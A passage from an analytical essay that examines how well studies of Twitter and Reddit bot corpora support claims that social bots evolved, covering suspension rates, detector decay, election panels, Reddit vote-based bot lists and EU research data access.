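Suspension rates do not follow account age here. The oldest group survived almost as well as the social spambots, while the scammers, who joined as late as any group, almost all disappeared. Pooling the two traditional groups with the fake followers gives Cresci's suspension rate of 60 per cent, but 93 per cent of the suspended accounts in that pool were fake followers. Without them the rate is 17 per cent. Cresci and colleagues concluded in 2017 that suspension depended on an account's type and behaviour, not its age. That is a sensible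 reading, but it means the figures are not evidence that bots became harder to remove over time.

The same study's detector tests also gave different results for different groups of "new" bots. Botometer caught 21 per cent of the Rome reposters but 95 per cent of the Amazon advertisers. The second figure should be treated with caution, because the reported accuracy for that test, 92 per cent, is lower than both the share of bots caught and the share of humans correctly left alone, which is impossible. Chao Yang's classifier, trained on his team's own set of spammers, caught 17 per cent of the reposters and 41 per cent of the advertisers. A method that Ahmed and Abulaish published in 2013 caught about 94 per cent of both groups after Cresci's team replaced one of its components. That method compares accounts with one another, so these bots mainly evaded detectors that classify accounts one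 at a time.

Cresci calls the failure of Chao Yang's classifier on the third wave "anecdotal evidence of bot evolution", which seems about right. Detectors often fail on other datasets from the same few years, so a failure does not show that a bot has a later design.

Some of Cresci's evidence doesn't depend on labelled accounts. He cites one count of more than 4,000 repositories with code for Twitter bots on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2016, and another of more than 40,000 public bot repositories by 2018. The second count may cover more than Twitter, and neither count measures how many bots were running. Still, the counts suggest that bot software was becoming easier to find.

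Qiao and colleagues' comparison of tone in four corpora improves on the twelve-year study in one respect, by including humans. In cresci-2015, bots and humans differed only modestly in tone. In TwiBot-20, they overlapped in several of the purposes for which they posted. They differed most clearly in fox8-23, the newest corpus, where the bots concentrated on sharing information and opinions. If bots had steadily become more like people, the newest ones should have been the hardest to tell from humans. But part of the difference in fox8-23 may arise because the human and bot posts come from different years.

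Their word "shift" is also ambiguous. In machine learning, a distribution shift means only that two datasets differ, and Qiao and colleagues name collection procedures among the possible causes. But they also describe a move "toward more concentrated, broadcast-oriented communication", which a reader could easily take to mean that bots changed over time.

### How long a detector lasts

If bots evolve, a detector trained on older bots should be less accurate on newer ones. To measure this, da Mata, Dias and Salles built six sets of 4,000 accounts in *Detecção de Bots Sociais*, half of them bots, to represent 2010, 2012, 2014, 2016, 2018 and 2021. They trained three kinds of classifier on ten profile features from each of the first five sets and tested them on the later sets. They took 75 per cent accuracy as the minimum for a useful classifier, and concluded that none stayed useful for more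 than four years and that the loss of accuracy reflected a gradual change in bots.

One of their own results contradicts the four-year limit, because a neural network trained on the 2016 set stayed above 75 per cent up to 2021. The decline also wasn't steady, since all three classifiers trained on the 2014 set did badly on the 2016 set and better on the 2018 set. If bots had become steadily less like those of 2014, the 2018 bots should have been harder to recognise than the 2016 ones. Da Mata and colleagues suggest that the 2018 accounts, which come from midterm-2018, were more uniform. Such a difference between datasets could equally explain some of the falls.

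A more basic problem is that the sets for 2012 and 2014 may contain many of the same bots. The team had no data for 2012, so it combined humans from caverlee-2011 with the bought followers in cresci-2017. Its bots for 2014 were the bought followers in cresci-2015, which came from the same purchase. If the team drew both samples at random, about 60 per cent of the bots in each set were also in the other. A classifier trained on the 2012 set could therefore do well on the 2014 set without being able to recognise later bots.

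The 2021 set consists only of accounts from the older corpora that were still on Twitter, with updated profiles. Of the 42,446 bots in midterm-2018, only 86 were still active when the team checked. A drop in accuracy on this set can't come from newly built bots. It might come from changes in the old accounts' profiles, or from errors that became more common among the remaining accounts as others disappeared.

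De Nicola, Petrocchi and Pratelli (2025) report a more optimistic result in *On the efficacy of old features for the detection of new bots*. They tested easy-to-compute features that Cresci's team had used on fake followers in 2015, such as follower counts and the share of posts with links, on corpora that they date to 2018 and 2019. The table gives the balanced accuracy of a random forest, one of five algorithms they tried.

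| Bots | Humans | Profile features | Posting features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botwiki-2019 | Celebrities | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Botwiki-2019 | Verified users | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Bought followers | Verified users | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Stock-2018 | Stock-2018 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Rtbust-2019 | Rtbust-2019 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The near-perfect scores come from the easy task of telling self-declared bots from famous or verified people. When the bots and humans come from the same collection, balanced accuracy is about 0.8, which is still well above chance and a better measure of how useful the features are.

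These results don't contradict the failures that Cresci and colleagues reported, because the two studies tested different things. De Nicola's team trained a new classifier for each pairing of a bot group with a human group, using nine tenths of the accounts for training and the rest for testing, and repeated this until every tenth had been tested. Each classifier was therefore trained on bots from the same source as the ones it was tested on. The experiment shows that researchers can keep the old measurements if they retrain the detector, but not that a detector trained in 2013 would still work.

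The bots were also older than the title suggests. De Nicola and colleagues give 2019 as the average creation year of the accounts in rtbust-2019, but that corpus consists of people and bots who reposted tweets in June 2018, so their accounts already existed by then. The bought followers are probably older than 2019 too. The years given as creation dates look like publication dates.

Because their classifiers missed many bought followers, De Nicola's team conclude that even this simple kind of bot has evolved. Attrition and the study's minimum number of posts could also explain the misses. Of 1,088 bought followers, 699 were still on Twitter in July 2020, and the study used only the 217 that had at least 400 posts. The fake followers in cresci-2017 had posted 58 times on average, so one with 400 posts is unusual and may well look more like a person. The balance of humans and bots also affected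 the results. When the team removed some of the humans but kept the same bots, the random forest using profile features caught 85 per cent of the fake followers, up from 73 per cent.

### The same accounts at two elections

A change in the mix of accounts can't create a trend if a researcher follows the same accounts throughout. *Evolution of bot and human behavior during elections* (Luceri, Deb and colleagues, 2019) monitored almost 245,000 accounts, both bots and humans. According to Help Net Security's *Bots evolving to better mimic humans during elections*, these accounts had discussed both the 2016 and 2018 American elections, and the bots had become better at copying human behaviour.

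This is a much better design than comparing two corpora, and the human accounts help control for changes in Twitter and for the differences between a presidential election and a midterm. But the study covers only accounts that were active in both years, so it misses bots that Twitter removed after 2016 and bots built for 2018. It can therefore be evidence that operators changed how they ran their surviving accounts, but not that the newest bots were more human-like than those they replaced.

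A detector supplied the labels, and in this design that alone can create an apparent trend. Suppose that 10,000 people discuss both elections, and that each year a random 5 per cent post so heavily that a detector flags them. If the researcher labels accounts by their behaviour in 2016, 500 people will count as bots. Only about 25 of them will look like bots again in 2018, so the other 95 per cent will seem to have learned to act like humans. If the researcher instead labels accounts by their behaviour in 2018, quiet accounts will seem to have turned into bots.

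Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Real people's habits last longer than in the example, so the effect would be smaller, but in the same direction. Luceri and colleagues could rule it out by scoring every account separately at each election and reporting the results under both sets of labels. Labels based on something other than posting, such as an operator's records or a purchase, would be better still, because the detector would not be selecting accounts by the behaviour under study.

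### Reddit's bots from 2005 to 2025

Reddit researchers can use an outside archive of posts, which Twitter researchers seldom have. *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* uses this archive to reconstruct the full posting histories of 3,389 bots. The earliest account dates from December 2005, six months after Reddit opened. The number of active bots grew quickly from about 2017, peaked during the pandemic and began to fall in early 2022. The paper also sorts the bots into 18 types, such as gaming, politics and moderation. Most types had appeared by 2016, none had disappeared, and their proportions hardly changed.

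Complete histories include the early years that a timeline cap would hide. Their dates also help identify what caused the loss of bots. Bot numbers had been falling for more than a year when Reddit announced in April 2023 that it would charge for automated access to its data. The charge, which many people blame for the loss, therefore can't have started the decline, though bots' submissions did drop almost to zero for a time after it took effect in July.

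The weak point is how the team found the bots. Reddit users reply "good bot" or "bad bot" to accounts they believe to be automated, and two websites counted these votes. One site ran from 2020 to 2023. The other opened in 2018, using data from a predecessor, and was still running in 2026. The team kept every account with at least ten votes. This threshold makes it unlikely that an account was included only because people jokingly called a human a bot, but it also favours bots that are openly automated, popular and long-lived. The team acknowledges this bias and adds that covert bots may delete their accounts before they collect ten votes.

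The voting period also affects the trend. Suppose 100 bots start every year, each lasts three calendar years, and each gets five votes a year once voting begins in 2018. There are always 300 active bots, but a bot needs two years of voting to reach the threshold, so the list omits all bots that started before 2017. It will show no active bots in 2016, 100 in 2017, 200 in 2018 and 300 in 2019. The real list isn't as extreme, because many bots lasted longer. But its rapid growth begins at about the same time as voting, so some of that growth probably comes from the method.

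The decline is harder to dismiss. The newest bots have had less time to collect votes, but this would mainly affect the last year or two, and the team found no systematic trend in the voting that would explain the decline. But users may have become worse at recognising bots, especially those that use language models, so the team warns that fewer recognised bots need not mean less automation.

Measuring bots' activity gives a different picture from counting their accounts. The team left AutoModerator, Reddit's official moderation bot, out of most of the analysis. It has written more than 600 million comments, and the decline in bots' comments disappears when this one account is included.

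The stable mix of types is less surprising given how the team defined them. They calculated each bot's features over its whole history and assigned it a single type, so no bot could change type. Thirteen of the 23 features describe the topics of a bot's posts, so a gaming type will persist as long as people run bots that post about games. The types also overlap considerably, with an average silhouette score of 0.245 out of a maximum of 1. This score measures how well accounts fit their own group compared with the nearest other one. Still, the proportions of the types could have changed and didn't, which is evidence about the bots that users noticed.

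The behaviour of the "conversational" bots clearly changed. Their submissions rose sharply at the end of 2020, when some ran on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2019, and talked to one another in forums set up for the purpose. No bot could have used GPT-2 this way before the model existed. To show only that some bots began to do something new, a researcher needs correctly labelled examples with reliable dates, not a representative sample. The fox8 bots, which used ChatGPT, are equally good evidence of this kind. Neither group shows how common such bots were.

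### Accounts that platforms removed

Platforms can preserve posts that are normally lost when accounts are suspended. In October 2018 Twitter published the posts of several thousand accounts that it linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency and to Iran, and it released data on more state-backed operations in later years. Researchers could read posts that were no longer on the site and follow one operation over several years, without rehydrating anything. The data still had some gaps because Twitter left out posts that the owners had already deleted.

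Twitter's staff decided which operations to investigate, which accounts to attribute to them and which cases to publish. This is a problem for a history of bots because, if the operations in a later release behave differently from those in an earlier one, the operators may have changed their methods or Twitter may have looked in new places. Outsiders can't repeat the investigations to find out which.

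The label is also different, because Twitter identified accounts by who was behind them. The Internet Research Agency paid people to write posts, so a corpus that marks all the agency's accounts as bots would be wrong if bots are defined by automation. Cresci and colleagues include platform removals among the substitutes for ground truth that make labels less reliable. The archives are strongest for comparing one operation with itself over time, because the operator stays the same. Even then, the researcher needs ordinary accounts from the same years to separate the operator's decisions from changes on Twitter.

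### What a corpus would have to record

Cresci and colleagues offer a checklist that covers a study from design to publication. They recommend that researchers define the bots they are looking for, keep to that definition, publish their labelling rules, test several cut-offs, check some of a detector's output by hand and share the data. A study that did all this would avoid many of the problems in the dispute over Botometer.

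The checklist is mainly about detecting bots at one time, though, and some of it does not suit studying how bots have changed. Its advice to favour recent data is good for building a detector, but researchers measuring change also need old data collected and labelled in the same way as the new. A corpus for measuring change should record more than the checklist requires.

Each label needs a date and a full record of where it came from, including the annotators' criteria. With such records, De Nicola's team could have seen that their 2019 bots were older than that, and da Mata's team could have seen that two of their periods included bots from the same purchase.

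The corpus should also keep a snapshot of each account from the day it was labelled, including the profile, the total number of posts and the posts the annotators saw. Later researchers could then check the label against the original evidence and notice missing posts. If privacy rules prevent publication, an archive could hold the snapshots and let approved researchers use them.

Annotators change, as bots do, so each new round of labelling should relabel some old snapshots, mixed with the new ones and with the dates hidden as far as possible. Suppose that annotators in 2020 labelled 40 per cent of a sample as bots, and a new team labels 55 per cent of the same snapshots as bots. The snapshots are identical, so the 15-point difference comes from the annotators. Without this check, the new team would have reported it as a rise in bots. Annotators should also label the same accounts separately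 from their current activity, to find any that have been sold, hijacked or abandoned.

Humans need to come from the same search and the same period as the bots. If B₁ and B₂ are the bots' averages at two dates and H₁ and H₂ are the humans', then the change in bots beyond the change among humans is

(B₂ − B₁) − (H₂ − H₁).

If the share of posts containing links rises from 30 to 50 per cent for bots and from 25 to 40 per cent for humans, only 5 points of the bots' 20-point rise are specific to bots. This assumes that a new feature or rule on the platform would have affected both groups equally, which is more plausible if the humans are people who discussed the same subject as the bots than if they are celebrities.

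Results should appear separately for each corpus and, where possible, each operator. Extra accounts from the same operator add little information. Suppose that k operators each run m accounts, and let ρ measure how similar one operator's accounts are, from 0 for no more alike than any other bots to 1 for identical. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent accounts that would be equally informative:

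km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With ten operators, 1,000 accounts each and ρ = 0.5, the 10,000 accounts provide about as much information as 20 independent accounts. Doubling the number of accounts per operator leaves this figure at about 20, while doubling the number of operators raises it to about 40. A corpus of 50 small botnets would therefore support claims about change better than a corpus of three enormous botnets.

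Finally, researchers need to repeat the collection. Each year, a team could buy followers from several sellers, run the same decoys, or label a random sample of accounts under one set of rules. The first two methods would still miss most kinds of bot, but for the same reasons each time, at least until sellers and spammers learned to recognise the researchers. A random sample would come closest to satisfying the coverage premise, but it would be expensive because most of the accounts would belong to people. Annotators would still overlook the best-disguised bots.

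### Access to platform data in Europe

Repeated samples of this kind require regular access to a platform's data. The European Union's Digital Services Act now gives some researchers a legal right to request this access. Article 40 applies to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers who meet certain conditions can ask a platform directly for data that are public on its site. For data that aren't public, they apply to a national regulator, which can vet them and require the platform to cooperate. Both kinds of request must be for research on systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections.

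The detailed rules for the second route, which took effect on 29 October 2025, give archives of moderated content and accounts as an example of what researchers can request. Access through this route could help with the two premises that outsiders find hardest to establish, because a platform can draw a truly random sample of its accounts and may know which accounts it suspended, when and why.

The legal right to data has not guaranteed access, least of all to X, the source of most of the corpora. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The right does not cover networks with fewer than 45 million users. Vetted researchers must also keep the data secure, which may prevent them from publishing the accounts they label, so other teams might have to apply for access to check the labels. The Act gives access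 only to records that a platform still has, so a team could use it to start a yearly sample in 2026 but not to recover posts from 2013 that have since been lost.
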